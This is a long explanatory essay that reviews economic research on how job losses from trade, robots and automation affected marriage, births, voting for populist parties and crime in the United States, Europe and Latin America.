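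Kearney and Wilson still think it quite possible that worse prospects for men drove the earlier decline in marriage, and that having children outside marriage had become normal by the time men's pay recovered. If so, a policy that prevents job losses would do more for marriage than one that replaces the jobs twenty years later.

The shale boom was also a fairly weak test of whether relative pay matters. Judging from the figures, women's earnings per job fell by only about 1% relative to men's in the busiest areas. Shenhav estimated that a 10% rise in women's relative pay reduced the married share by 4.7 percentage points. At that rate, the boom would have raised the married share by about half a point. The expected increase should be somewhat larger because the extra jobs also went mainly to men, but it could still be easy to miss.

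### Robots in the United States

Industrial robots weld, paint, assemble and pack. The number of them in American factories, relative to all workers in the economy, rose by about 78% between 2005 and 2016. Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2021, *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*) studied 741 commuting zones over those years. They measured exposure to robots in the same way as import exposure, but replaced imports with the number of robots each industry uses per 1,000 workers. They predicted American robot use from robot use in the same industries in nine European countries, much as Autor and colleagues did with Chinese exports.

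The table shows the effect of one standard deviation more exposure, or 1.9 robots per 1,000 workers, on people aged 16 to 50.

| Outcome | Average, % | Effect, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 41.2 | −0.4 (not significant) |
| Divorced | 9.8 | +0.9 |
| Living with an unmarried partner | 3.9 | +0.4 |
| Women who gave birth in the past year | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| Women who were married and gave birth | 3.3 | −0.4 |
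| Women who were unmarried and gave birth | 1.9 | +0.3 |

Total births didn't change, but births to married women fell by an estimated 12% and births to unmarried women rose by an estimated 15%. These percentages compare places with very different numbers of robots. The national average rose by only about 1.1 robots per 1,000 workers over the period, so the average place would have experienced a little over half of each effect.

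Men's income fell by 5.8% and women's by a statistically insignificant 1.6%. Yet the share of men with a job rose by about 3 percentage points, probably because service jobs replaced better-paid factory work. The China shock, by contrast, reduced men's employment. Divorce rose in places where more men were working, which suggests that men's employment alone can't explain what happened to families. The cause could be the fall in men's pay itself or the fall relative to women's pay, and Anelli and colleagues can't separate the two.

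The researchers checked whether families in these places were already changing between 1980 and 1990. Where they found differences, cohabitation and births outside marriage had grown more slowly in places that later had more robots, the opposite of the later pattern. The results also held when they excluded the electronics industry, which contributed more than any other to the estimates.

### Robots in Sweden

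Swedish records make it possible to follow individual people instead of towns. Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy (2026), in *Technological Change, Labour Markets and Family Behaviours in Sweden*, used population registers for 1994 to 2017, covering more than 3 million women and 3 million men aged 18 to 45. They measured the growth in robots in each person's industry, minus the growth one would expect from higher output alone:

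robot exposure = (robots now − robots in 1993) ÷ workers in 1993 − output growth × robots in 1993 ÷ workers in 1993

If an industry had 1,000 workers and 10 robots in 1993, and now has 50 robots and twice the output, its exposure is 40 − 10 = 30 robots per 1,000 workers.

The results are hazard ratios, where 1 means no difference. A ratio of 0.96 for first births means that, among people who don't yet have children, one standard deviation more exposure is associated with a 4% lower chance of having a first child in any given period.

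| Group | First birth, women | First birth, men | Marriage, women | Marriage, men | Divorce, women | Divorce, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All employed | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Employed, upper secondary school or less | 1.01 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Employed, further education below a degree | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| Employed, degree | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
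| Out of work, by robots in last job's industry | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 1.05 |

Average effects on people in work are weak. Matysiak and colleagues conclude that robots reduced births and marriage and raised divorce among women and men with low and medium education, while highly educated people did as well as before or better. The table supports some of these findings better than others. The clearest contrast is in divorce, which became more common among the least educated and much less common among graduates. But the marriage ratios for employed people without degrees lie between 0.98 and 1.02, too close to 1 to show much of a decline, and men with further education below a degree were less likely to divorce.

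The effects were larger among people who had left an industry that used robots and had no job. When the researchers predicted Swedish robot use from Finland's, to exclude purely Swedish causes, the reduction in first births in this group grew to 12% for women and 17% for men. The men were also 13% less likely to marry. People who stay out of work may differ in health or skills from those who find another job, so robots may not have caused the whole difference.

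Swedish fertility fell from 1.98 children per woman in 2010 to 1.43 in 2024, and robots explain little of this. Most displaced workers found other jobs, though often worse ones, and the losses among less educated people partly offset gains among graduates. Robots may also have led some Swedes to live together instead of marrying, as they seem to have done in the United States, but the registers didn't identify unmarried couples before 2011.

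### European regions and Chinese provinces

In Europe, the effect of robots on births also varies with a region's education and skills. Matysiak and colleagues summarise their own 2023 study, in which robots reduced births in industrial, low-skilled or technologically lagging regions, while births rose in more prosperous regions with better-educated people. They also describe a 2025 study by Costanzo, in which people responded to robots by having children earlier where the local workforce had low or high skills, and later where most workers had medium skills. The findings for low-skilled places are not fully consistent, though having children earlier isn't the same as having more of them.

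*Crisis or New Norm?*, a 2026 conference paper on China, links the number of robots in each province to 53,230 survey responses from 2006 to 2018. In provinces with more robots, people married later and less often, cohabited and divorced more, and intended to have fewer children. The paper attributes this partly to men losing their advantage as breadwinners while women's employment improved, and partly to more permissive attitudes. Comparing provinces is a crude method, because the ones that installed the most robots were probably also richer and more urban, and attitudes to marriage may have changed faster there for other reasons.

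### Education, welfare and lost pay

Education seems to matter because the same robots can replace one worker and make another more valuable. When a Swedish factory invests in a welding robot, the engineer who programs it may get a raise while a welder loses his job. In regions with many graduates, their gains can hide the welders' losses in the regional average. The local share of graduates may also affect how well a place recovers from a shock. Krause (2025) found that the decline of American coal between 2007 and 2017 did more harm in counties that had lost more of their graduates because of economic changes in the 1980s.

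Sweden's unemployment benefits, job protection and strong unions may explain why the average effects there are small. Matysiak and colleagues expect larger effects in countries with weaker protection, and the American results on divorce and births fit that. But the comparison is loose, because the American study measures whole towns, including shop workers who lost customers when factories automated, while the Swedish study measures individual workers.

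Losing a job appears to damage family life more than missing a pay rise. Robots in Sweden mostly slowed wage growth or moved people into worse jobs. Family life changed little for people who stayed employed, and differences were larger among those without work. Similarly, marriage fell clearly in the American coal and oil busts, but not significantly where robots lowered men's pay while more men found jobs.

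Among Swedes without work, first births were lower by about the same amount for women and men, but third births were 11% lower for women and 3% lower for men. If couples specialized, with one partner earning and the other caring for children, we would expect the opposite, because a woman with worse job prospects gives up less pay by staying home with a child. The result fits better with couples pooling their incomes, at least in a country where most couples rely on two wages.

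## What happened when women's jobs disappeared

Women held most of the jobs in telephone exchanges and typing pools and many of the jobs in clothing factories. Over the last hundred years, technology or foreign competition eliminated much of this work. Young women who came of age afterwards mostly found other jobs, while women who already held the jobs often ended up with lower pay or no work. The effects on marriage and births are less clear, because studies of whole towns and studies of individual women have produced different results.

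### Telephone operators

Until the late 1910s, operators connected nearly all American telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. About 4% of young, white, American-born working women were operators in 1920. Around 40% of operators left each year, so roughly one in seven white women born in the United States around 1900 did the job at some point. Dial telephones let callers make their own connections. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, began installing them in 1919, and by 1940 they made up 60% of its network.

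Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied about 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched to dial telephones by 1940. The switch took a few minutes. Similar places made it years apart. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939. Larger cities tended to switch sooner, so the study controlled for city size. The number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city switched.

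To find out what happened to women who were already operators, the researchers had to follow them from one census to the next, which is difficult because most women changed their surname when they married. They used family trees that descendants had built on the genealogy site FamilySearch to trace about 27,000 operators over ten years. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood.

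Ten years on, operators in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those in cities that hadn't, a drop of about a third. Women aged 26 or over were about 7 points less likely to have any job, while the effect on younger women was smaller and less certain. Operators who were still working were in occupations that paid about 5% less. Very few moved to other jobs in the telephone industry. Of 78 displaced operators in a government survey published in 1933, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later, 33 had found work elsewhere (mostly in shops, offices and private switchboards), and 27 were in neither group.

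Marriage and births hardly changed among the younger operators. Unmarried operators aged 26 or over became 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to marry, but the estimate is barely distinguishable from zero.

Women who came of age after the switch did better. The share of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 0.66 points, but the share with any job rose by 0.03 points. Other work made up the difference:

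| Job | Change in share of young working women, points |
|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.51 |
| Restaurant worker | +0.81 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.52 |
| Beauty parlour worker | +0.12 |

Women in their early twenties often became secretaries, which paid about as well as operating a switchboard, while teenagers more often waited tables. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that hadn't employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that employers found new work for young women once the telephone company stopped hiring them.

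This recovery is uncertain. The 0.03-point estimate has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, so the figures can't quite rule out a net loss as large as the loss of operators' jobs. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the switch.

The share of young women who were married changed by 0.08 percentage points. In the American towns that lost women's factory jobs to Chinese imports, there were about 2 more married women for every 2.6 factory jobs that women lost. At that rate, the switch to dial would have raised the married share by about half a percentage point, which is also within the margin of error. Theories of marriage would predict little change if young women found other jobs at similar pay.

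### Typists and secretaries

Secretarial work, where would-be operators had found jobs, began to shrink a few decades later as computers spread through offices. Sandra Black and Alexandra Spitz-Oener, who studied West Germany, found that women's work became much less routine, while men's stayed about as routine as before. Women also spent more time on analysis and dealing with people, and these changes account for a substantial part of the narrowing pay gap between men and women.

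Matias Cortes, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found something similar among American graduates. Since 1980, women with degrees have become more likely to work in well-paid professional and managerial jobs, and men with degrees less likely. The economists attribute this partly to employers valuing social skills more in such jobs.

Neither study shows that typists became managers. Women's work can become less routine on average because older typists retire and younger women go to university. A secretary without a degree may have gained nothing. Women without degrees have also lost ground in the American jobs most exposed to AI since 2017–19.

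Computers eliminated many women's jobs during decades when women's pay was rising relative to men's. If the effect on marriage depends on relative pay, as Shenhav's estimates for the United States imply, the loss of typing jobs would not necessarily have raised marriage rates. It also matters what other work is available to women, and which women can get it.

### Danish textile workers

Trade provides a cleaner test than computers because changes in trade are easier to date. EU quotas limited imports of many Chinese textiles. After China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, the EU removed them in 2002 and 2005. *Globalization, Gender, and the Family* (Keller and Utar, 2018) followed about 10,000 Danes who worked full-time in textile and clothing firms in 1999. Just under half worked for firms that made goods protected by the quotas, and the others worked for firms that made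 other goods. The two groups had similar ages, pay and family lives before the quotas were removed.

Men and women suffered the same initial loss but recovered differently. The table shows the average yearly effect in 2002–09 of having worked for an exposed firm. Effects on earnings and income are percentages of each worker's level before the shock, and the last two rows cover workers who were single and aged 18 to 39 in 1999.

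| Outcome | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings from the 1999 employer, % | −15 | −14 |
| Earnings from any employer, % | +2 | −8 |
| Income including benefits, % | +3 | +2 |
| Children born to date, per 100 workers | −3 | +7 |
| Married since 1999, percentage points | −5.5 | +1.7 |

Each figure for women is the effect on men plus the gap between the effects on women and men. Keller and Utar mainly test that gap, which is statistically significant for earnings and marriage and borderline for births. Among single workers, the effect of exposure on the chance of marrying was about 7 percentage points higher for women than for men, mostly because exposed men married less. Among all textile workers aged 18 to 39, including those with partners, births rose no more for women than for men.

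Women lost earnings because they spent longer unemployed and took lower-paid jobs. Many exposed workers left industry, and by 2009, 44% of exposed workers were in services, compared with 31% of unexposed workers. The earnings gap between men and women was large only among workers young enough to have children. Danish unemployment insurance and other benefits made up for the lost pay, so women's total income did not fall.

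Keller and Utar attribute the results to the biological clock. A woman in her late thirties who loses her job would have to retrain, or prove herself to a new employer, in the last years when she could have a baby. She can't easily do both, so she may choose the baby. A man of the same age can put off having children. The gap in births between women and men was widest for workers who were 37 in 1999, and therefore about 40 when the quotas ended, which fits this explanation. But the groups were small, and among workers in their late thirties the gap was statistically significant only at ages 36 and 37.

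They then repeated the analysis for 1.65 million private-sector workers, measuring exposure by the growth of Chinese imports in each worker's industry. Women's births and marriages again rose relative to men's. Among women aged 18 to 39, exposure raised births more for graduates, professionals and machine operators than for other women, and reduced them in service occupations. Births among office clerks did not change detectably.

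Exposed women in the textile study also became less likely than exposed men to divorce. If wives were staying for their husbands' pay, the effect should have been larger where husbands earned more, and it wasn't. Keller and Utar conclude that women did not use marriage as insurance against losing their jobs. That result may be specific to Denmark, where the state already provides much of that insurance.

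### Women who lost jobs in plant closures

Plant closures are useful for studying job loss because an employer that shuts down dismisses everyone, not just the workers it values least. Del Bono, Weber and Winter-Ebmer (2008), in *Clash of Career and Family*, used Austrian social security records to compare women whose firm had closed with similar women whose firm had not. The two groups had had similar numbers of births before the closures. Both three and six years later, the women who lost their jobs had had 5% to 10% fewer children. White-collar and higher-paid women accounted for most of the difference.

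Losing a job could affect births in four ways, according to the model the three economists set out:

- With less money coming in, a woman may feel she can't afford a child.
- While she is unemployed, time off costs her less pay, which makes it a cheaper moment to have one.
- Employers may be reluctant to hire a pregnant woman or the mother of a baby, so she may look for a job first.
- A baby may slow her progress in the new job just when pay would be rising fastest.

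To illustrate the last effect, suppose a woman's annual pay rises by €3,000 in each of her first four years with a firm and by €500 in each year after that, and that having a child halves her later rises. If she has a child after six years at the firm, then four years later she will be earning €1,000 a year less than if she hadn't. If she has a child just after starting at a new firm, she will be earning €6,000 a year less. A woman who has just changed firms therefore has good reason to wait until her pay levels off, and some women who wait never have the child.

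Only the second effect would raise births, so in Austria the other three together outweighed it. To separate the effect of lost income from that of a lost career, the researchers used differences in unemployment between industries, regions and years. Once they had accounted for the job loss itself, longer unemployment did not reduce births further. *Fertility and Economic Instability* (Del Bono, Weber and Winter-Ebmer, 2013), by the same team, found that white-collar women who lost career jobs still had fewer children six years later, however long they had been out of work.

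A shortage of income therefore seems a poor explanation for the fall in Austria. The fall was concentrated among white-collar women, which suggests that careers were the reason. Childcare policy probably wasn't the reason either. In the 1990s parents could take between eighteen months and two years of leave, on a flat benefit that did not depend on their previous pay. But mothers on leave also had the right to return to their old jobs, which women whose firms had closed could not do.

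Keller and Utar cite a Finnish study by Kristiina Huttunen and Jenni Kellokumpu which, like the Austrian one, found that skilled women had fewer children after losing their jobs. In Sweden, too, women who were out of work after leaving industries with many robots had about 10% fewer first births.

### Why the results for towns and for individuals differ

Local data from the United States suggest that births rise when women lose work, but most studies that follow the women themselves find that births fall or do not change.

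| Evidence | Whom the figure covers | Births after women's job losses |
|---|---|---|
| American towns exposed to Chinese imports (Autor and colleagues) | All women aged 20 to 39 in the area | Up by 2 a year per 1,000 women |
| American telephone operators (Feigenbaum and Gross) | Women who had been operators | No clear change |
| Danish textile firms (Keller and Utar) | Single workers aged 18 to 39 | Up relative to men |
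| Austrian plant closures (Del Bono and colleagues) | Women whose firm closed | Down 5% to 10% |
| Swedish industries with robots (Matysiak and colleagues) | Women out of work | First births down about 10% |

Part of the conflict comes from who is being counted. A one-unit female-industry shock removed factory jobs from about 26 in every 1,000 young women in an American commuting zone. In an average year, those 26 women would have had about two children between them. If losing a job cut their births by 10%, the area would have had 0.2 fewer births per 1,000 young women, too few to notice. The women who lost their jobs could therefore have had fewer children even if births in the area rose.

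The same arithmetic makes the rise in American births harder to explain. For those 26 women alone to account for the rise of 2 births per 1,000, their birth rate would have had to almost double. So the increase must have come largely from other people, perhaps because men in these places gained some factory jobs or because women who kept their jobs earned less. It may also be partly due to chance, since the estimate is only just statistically significant. The American rise in marriage is more robust, but it is very large for the number of jobs lost, so it probably includes couples in which the woman never worked in a factory.

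Counting alone can't explain the Danish result, because that study also followed individuals. Keller and Utar suggest that the welfare system matters because benefits replaced lost pay, giving Danish women less reason to put off a baby for lack of money, and because women lost less pay by taking time off while unemployed. They contrast this with the United States, where Chinese imports reduced marriage. But the American fall came from the loss of men's jobs. Where women's jobs disappeared, American marriage rates rose too, so the results from the two countries are more similar than this contrast implies.

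Differences in welfare also don't explain the wider pattern well. After women lost jobs, births fell in Austria and Sweden, which support new parents generously, and rose in American towns, where laid-off women could expect much less help. The period studied doesn't explain the differences either, because the American, Danish and Swedish studies cover many of the same years.

The kind of job women lost fits these findings better. The women's jobs that American towns lost to Chinese imports were in factories, where pay may not have risen much with experience, so a laid-off machinist may have had less to lose by having a baby before finding her next job. Births also rose among Danish machine operators, possibly for the same reason. Austrian white-collar women, who had careers to rebuild, had fewer children after losing their jobs. Births rose among Danish professionals, though, which doesn't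 fit this pattern. The Austrian and Danish studies may still be compatible if women who lose career jobs at 30 postpone having children, while those who lose them at 40 have a child while they still can, but neither study tests this directly.

A couple's need for a second income probably matters less for births than one might expect. If it were the main influence, the Austrian women who stayed unemployed longest should have had the fewest children, but they did not. The Swedish finding that third births fell more among women without work than among men fits the second-income explanation and the Austrian career explanation equally well. The evidence against the second-income explanation is weaker for marriage, because it comes mainly from Denmark, where benefits replaced much of the lost income.

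The Austrian white-collar women probably included clerical workers, and the Danish study reports on clerical workers separately. For these workers, the evidence on individual women ranges from no detectable change in births to a fall of up to a tenth. It shows no sign of the rise in births found in American factory towns.

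## Votes, crime and unrest after job losses

Job losses can change a place's politics as well as its families. The result is often called "political instability", which can mean that voters change parties, citizens lose trust in government, or people turn to violence. These don't always happen together. A town can switch parties in a calm, high-turnout election, and a country can have widespread distrust of politicians but very little violence. The evidence on voting is the strongest, and much of it comes from studies of Chinese imports and industrial robots, which economists also used to study marriage.

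### Chinese imports and American elections

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, compared American places where competition from China grew by different amounts between 2002 and 2010. They measured import exposure much as in the marriage study. Congressional districts don't follow the borders of commuting zones, so they divided the country into 3,772 pieces, each the overlap of a county and a district, and gave each piece the exposure of its commuting zone. They also left out the two-year periods in which a state redrew a district's borders, because that alone can change which party wins.

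The table compares places at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure. In most rows, their import exposure differs by 0.49 percentage points, or about half of a unit trade shock.

| Outcome | Period | Effect of higher exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cable news viewers watching Fox News, a conservative channel | 2004–12 | +5 points |
| Campaign donations from liberal donors | 2002–10 | +35% |
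| Campaign donations from moderate donors | 2002–10 | +12% (not significant) |
| Campaign donations from conservative donors | 2002–10 | +23% |
| Turnout among registered voters | 2002–10 | +2.6 points |
| Republican share of votes for Congress | 2002–10 | −0.5 points (not significant) |
| Chance of electing a Republican to Congress | 2002–10 | +12 points |
| Chance of electing a conservative Republican | 2002–16 | +13 points |
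| Republican share of votes for president | 2000–16 | +1 point |

Many of these estimates are imprecise. Those for conservative donors, conservative Republicans and presidential votes are significant only at the 10% level, and the economists call their evidence "strong though not definitive".

Republicans won more seats in exposed places without winning more votes, probably because they gained in close districts. For example, if their share of the vote fell from 70% to 64% in one district and rose from 48% to 51% in another, their average would drop from 59% to 57.5%, but they would hold two seats instead of one.

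In counties where most people of voting age were non-Hispanic White, exposure to the shock raised the chance of electing a conservative Republican. Elsewhere it raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat, by 21.5 percentage points between 2002 and 2016. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both kinds of county. Republicans gained overall because about 86% of districts had a White majority. Autor and colleagues suggest that racial groups may compete harder for public money when a place collects less tax and claims more benefits. Hard times may also strengthen people's attachment to their own group, which politicians can exploit.

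Exposure to Chinese imports made little difference to Republicans' chances of winning until 2010, when voters elected many members of the right-wing Tea Party movement to Congress. Most of the growth in those imports had already happened by then. If job losses alone had moved voters to the right, the change should have appeared sooner.

Other economists have found effects in the opposite direction. According to Autor and colleagues, Che and colleagues found that Democrats gained votes for Congress in exposed counties, and that exposure seemed to hurt Republican presidential candidates between 1992 and 2008. Autor and colleagues note that this period is earlier than theirs and includes elections with a sitting president running. They also cite two studies in which voters punished the party in power for the effects of import competition. Job losses may therefore push voters away from the party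 in power, or towards whichever party promises to protect them, which in the United States has not always been the same party.

### Nationalist parties and the Brexit vote

In Western Europe, import competition has helped the radical right more consistently. Colantone and Stanig studied 76 general elections in 15 countries between 1988 and 2007 in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (2017). They used the mix of industries in each of 198 regions to measure growth in Chinese imports per worker over the two years before each election, and used American imports from China to exclude import growth with European causes. They compared regions only within the same country and election, so changes in national mood can't explain their results.

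A region at the 75th percentile of exposure had about €50 more imports per worker than one at the 25th. This difference raised the radical right's vote share by about 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 5%. More exposed regions also moved towards nationalist and right-wing parties in general.

Many radical-right parties favour low taxes and free markets at home, which makes them an odd choice for someone who has lost a factory job. Colantone and Stanig explain this choice by the failure of an older bargain. After the Second World War, Western governments opened their markets to trade and offered generous welfare to people who lost out. As companies became freer to move to low-tax countries, governments found it harder to pay for this welfare, and voters stopped believing the promise. Parties that offered protection from imports then became more attractive, even if they also wanted to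 cut benefits.

In *Globalisation and Brexit*, Colantone and Stanig applied their method to the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU. They covered 167 British regions, where Chinese imports had grown by an average of €320 per worker. A rise of one standard deviation in the import shock increased the Leave vote by two percentage points. Within Wales, they would expect the Leave vote to be 4.5 points higher in the Gwent Valleys, where exposure was high, than in Cardiff, where it was low. The actual gap was 16 points, so import competition explains a little over a quarter of it.

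*Not so far east* replicated the Brexit result and found that imports from Central and Eastern Europe appear to have been a larger shock than those from China. It also found some signs that voters distinguished between the two, so a region's reaction to Chinese imports may not predict its reaction to other imports well.

These studies measure how regions react more than how laid-off workers do. Colantone and Stanig found that imports had much the same effect on the votes of service workers, public employees and unemployed people in both Western Europe and Britain, wherever they could make the comparison. Hays, Lim and Spoon argue that people hurt by globalisation are no more likely than others to support right-wing populists, but that exposed regions are more likely to do so. If so, a person's vote depends less on their own job than on what is happening in their region.

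### Robots and the radical right

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, estimated how exposed each person was instead of giving everyone in a region the same score. The researchers could not simply use people's current jobs, because robots might already have pushed them out of their old ones. They estimated the jobs that someone with the same characteristics, such as age, sex and education, would probably have held in that region before robots spread:

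vulnerability = sum over occupations of (chance of holding the occupation × how easily machines could do it) × pace of robot adoption in the country

Suppose a man without a degree would have had a 50% chance of a factory job, which scores 0.8 for automation, and a 50% chance of a building or driving job, which scores 0.4. His total is 0.6 before it is multiplied by the pace of adoption. If a woman with the same education would have had a 20% chance of a factory job and an 80% chance of care or shop work, which scores 0.2, her total is 0.32. These figures are invented, but they show how the measure can differ between men and women in the same town.

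People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi, the researchers' university. This is a large effect, since the average likelihood was again about 5%. It is five times the effect of Chinese imports on a region's vote, but the two can't be compared directly because one is for individuals and the other for regions.

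The result held after the researchers controlled for hostility to immigrants, traditional values and a sense of losing status. These controls rule out some alternative explanations, but they could also lead to an underestimate of the effect of robots if automation makes people more hostile to immigrants or more anxious about their status.

Politicians, like voters, respond to automation. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Robotization and the Political Response of Politicians*, found that Donald Trump made more campaign visits in the last weeks of the 2016 campaign to commuting zones with more robots. Zones with one standard deviation more exposure to robots received 0.8 more visits in October, about as many as the average zone received in total, though that estimate is only marginally significant. Hillary Clinton's visits showed no such pattern.

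On average, robots made no difference to how conservatively a zone's members of the House of Representatives voted. In areas with many manufacturing jobs, the representatives' votes moved to the right by 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. So the change in voting after job losses may come partly from what candidates offer and where they campaign, not only from what voters want.

### How much of populism economic shocks explain

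Margalit (2019), in *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered*, argues that economic insecurity explains only a modest share of support for populists, politicians who claim to speak for ordinary people against a corrupt elite. He also argues that voters' concern about immigration has little to do with how it affects their finances, and that researchers neglect the possibility that cultural discontent makes people unhappy about the economy.

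The Brexit study reaches a different view of immigration. Colantone and Stanig found no sign that areas with more immigrants were more likely to vote Leave, but people in areas more exposed to Chinese imports had more negative views of immigrants. They conclude that immigration was partly a scapegoat for economic decline. Their result shows that trade can affect attitudes to immigration, but not that it is the main influence on them, so it is compatible with most of what Margalit says.

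A review from George Washington University's Illiberalism Studies Program suggests a larger role for the economy. It covered 36 studies and found that economic shocks and insecurity typically explain about a third of recent surges in populism. All 36 studies reported a link, which is somewhat suspicious because Che and colleagues found that import competition helped the Democrats. Researchers who find no effect may have more trouble publishing, or may not write about populism at all.

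The two estimates may be closer than they look, because a surge is only part of a party's support. If a populist party grows from 10% to 16% of the vote and economic shocks explain a third of the increase, they account for two points, or an eighth of the party's total vote.

Two percentage points can still decide an election. Margalit, in *Economic causes of populism*, distinguishes a factor that explains most of the populist vote from one that changes who wins. Autor and colleagues calculated that if the China shock had been half as large, Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan in 2016, and with them the presidency. Trump won each of the three states by less than one percentage point. The calculation is hypothetical, since it changes imports and holds everything else about the election constant. By the same reasoning, almost anything that affected one voter in a hundred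 would have changed the result.

### Trust and turnout

Economic insecurity may stop more people from voting than it leads to vote for populist parties. Luigi Guiso, Helios Herrera, Massimo Morelli and Tommaso Sonno estimated both effects among European voters in a draft paper, according to the extract in Supply Side Liberal's *There is a cultural channel causing people to vote for populism* (2017). Moving from no insecurity to insecurity made a person 21 percentage points less likely to vote. It raised the chance of voting for a populist party by 14.5% of the average, so a party that normally attracts 10% of people would attract about 11.5%. The economists also treat falling trust in political parties as one way insecurity leads people to vote for populists.

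That seems to contradict the American finding that turnout rose in places exposed to Chinese imports. But the people who lost most may have stayed at home while their neighbours, or campaigns that spent heavily in close districts, raised overall turnout. The United States also has only two large parties, so a disillusioned voter has fewer alternatives than in most of Europe.

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig's *We Were The Robots* (2019) found that Europeans more exposed to automation were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics. People can be dissatisfied with how democracy works without wanting to replace it. *Local economic shocks from globalisation* (British Politics and Policy at LSE, 2021) comes closer to showing a desire to replace it, linking local trade shocks to more authoritarian values, such as a preference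 for obedience and order, as well as to the Brexit vote.

Some people react through ordinary democratic politics. *It's the robots, stupid?* (2024) reports that workers at high risk of automation were more likely to vote against the government, whichever party was in power. The pattern was weaker among workers with permanent contracts, more education or a legal right to a say in how their company is run. So people seem to react to the risk of losing their livelihood, which depends on their legal protection as well as on the technology.

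### Whether women vote as men do after job losses

There is little evidence on whether displaced women vote as displaced men do. Autor and colleagues split their results by race but not by sex. Colantone and Stanig controlled for sex in their survey of 60,172 European voters and found that women were 1.3 percentage points less likely than men to vote for the radical right. They did not test whether Chinese imports changed women's votes by as much as men's.

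The closest study, *Breadwinner Backlash* (Clark, Khoban and Zucker, 2022), examines the decline of male-dominated industries such as coal and steel. It argues that when men lose work and income shifts from husbands to wives, some people want a return to the old division of labour and support right-wing parties that promise it. Its data on local labour markets, couples and politics support the theory. The theory implies that job losses among women should not produce the same reaction, because husbands' share of the couple's income would rise. But it concerns a grievance about the household, and a woman who loses her job could have other grievances.

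A better test would split import exposure into male-industry and female-industry shocks, as in the marriage study, and compare their effects on votes. If people vote according to how their region is doing, as the European results suggest, the two shocks should have similar effects, and men's votes should change when women's jobs disappear. If votes change because men lose status, only the male-industry shock should increase the radical right's vote.

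Noam Gidron and Peter Hall argue that low social status helps explain support for right-wing populists. In surveys from 20 rich democracies, people who placed themselves lower on the social ladder were more likely to support these parties. In many of these countries, the relative status of men without a degree had fallen since 1987. Gidron and Hall treat economic and cultural change as joint causes of this decline. A man's standing may fall because his factory closes, employers value degrees more, or society no longer expects men to be in charge. On this account, a man could react to women's progress without losing any income.

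Status is hard to separate from money in practice, as a dispute about the 2016 American election shows. The political scientist Diana Mutz followed the same voters from 2012 to 2016 and reported that changes in their finances had little effect on whether they moved towards Trump. She reported that worries about America's position in the world and about White Americans becoming a minority, which she called status threat, mattered more. The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalysed the data and concluded that economic interests might have mattered at least as much. Someone who says in a survey that trade with China harms America may be thinking about national prestige or about local factory jobs.

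Status may also affect votes less than attitudes to women do. Anduiza and Rico (2025), in *Sexism and the Gender Gap in Support for the Radical Right*, found that men in Spain are more likely than women to vote for the radical-right party Vox mainly because they score higher on modern sexism, which includes the belief that discrimination against women is largely over. The differences between men and women that earlier researchers had emphasised explained little of the gap. But the survey can't show why men hold these views, and a worsening position at work could be one reason.

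### Young men and young women

Fifty years ago, men in Western democracies were more likely than women to vote for social democratic parties, but women have since moved to the left of men. The gap among young people has become wide in some countries. In 2024, John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* reported, using Gallup data, that American women aged 18 to 30 were 30 percentage points more liberal than men of the same age.

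The gap between men's and women's votes has not widened in this way among voters as a whole. The Lowe Down's *Is China Behind the New Wave of Republican Men?*, a blog post about the 2024 election, puts the gap in support for Trump at 10 points, within the range of 7 to 12 points in the previous seven presidential elections. Those elections cover most of the China shock. If the loss of factory jobs had moved men to the right but not women, the gap should have grown over that period. Men and women in the same towns may have moved together instead, which would fit the European evidence that whole regions respond.

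Generative AI can't have caused the political gap between young men and women either, because the gap opened before AI had affected many jobs. Job losses could still widen it, but if young women lost more office jobs than young men did, it's not obvious whether they would move further left, which would widen the gap, or turn against a left-wing government, which would narrow it.

### Crime after trade shocks

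The clearest evidence that job losses can lead to violence comes from Latin America. Melissa Dell, Benjamin Feigenberg and Kensuke Teshima studied Mexican towns that lost factory jobs to Chinese competition. Cocaine trafficking and violence increased in these towns, particularly where international drug gangs already operated. The economists reason that people who lose legal work have less to give up by joining a gang, and that gangs then fight over places where recruits are cheap to hire and trafficking is more profitable.

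They also found that unemployment increased violence most where it disproportionately affected men with little education. A comparable loss of women's jobs would probably cause less violence, because far fewer women join gangs, but no study has tested this directly with job losses that fell mainly on women. The effect in Mexico also depends on gangs offering work, so it's a poor guide to places without gangs.

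Rafael Dix-Carneiro, Rodrigo Soares and Gabriel Ulyssea studied the effects of Brazil's import tariff cuts in the 1990s. Regions whose industries lost more protection had a larger but temporary rise in crime. They considered several causes, including worse public services and greater inequality, and estimated that the loss of work and pay accounted for 75% to 93% of the effect. In both countries, the violence followed from changes in jobs, and marriage played no role.

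American evidence is weaker, because the estimated effect of the China shock on young men's deaths by homicide, relative to young women's, was uncertain.

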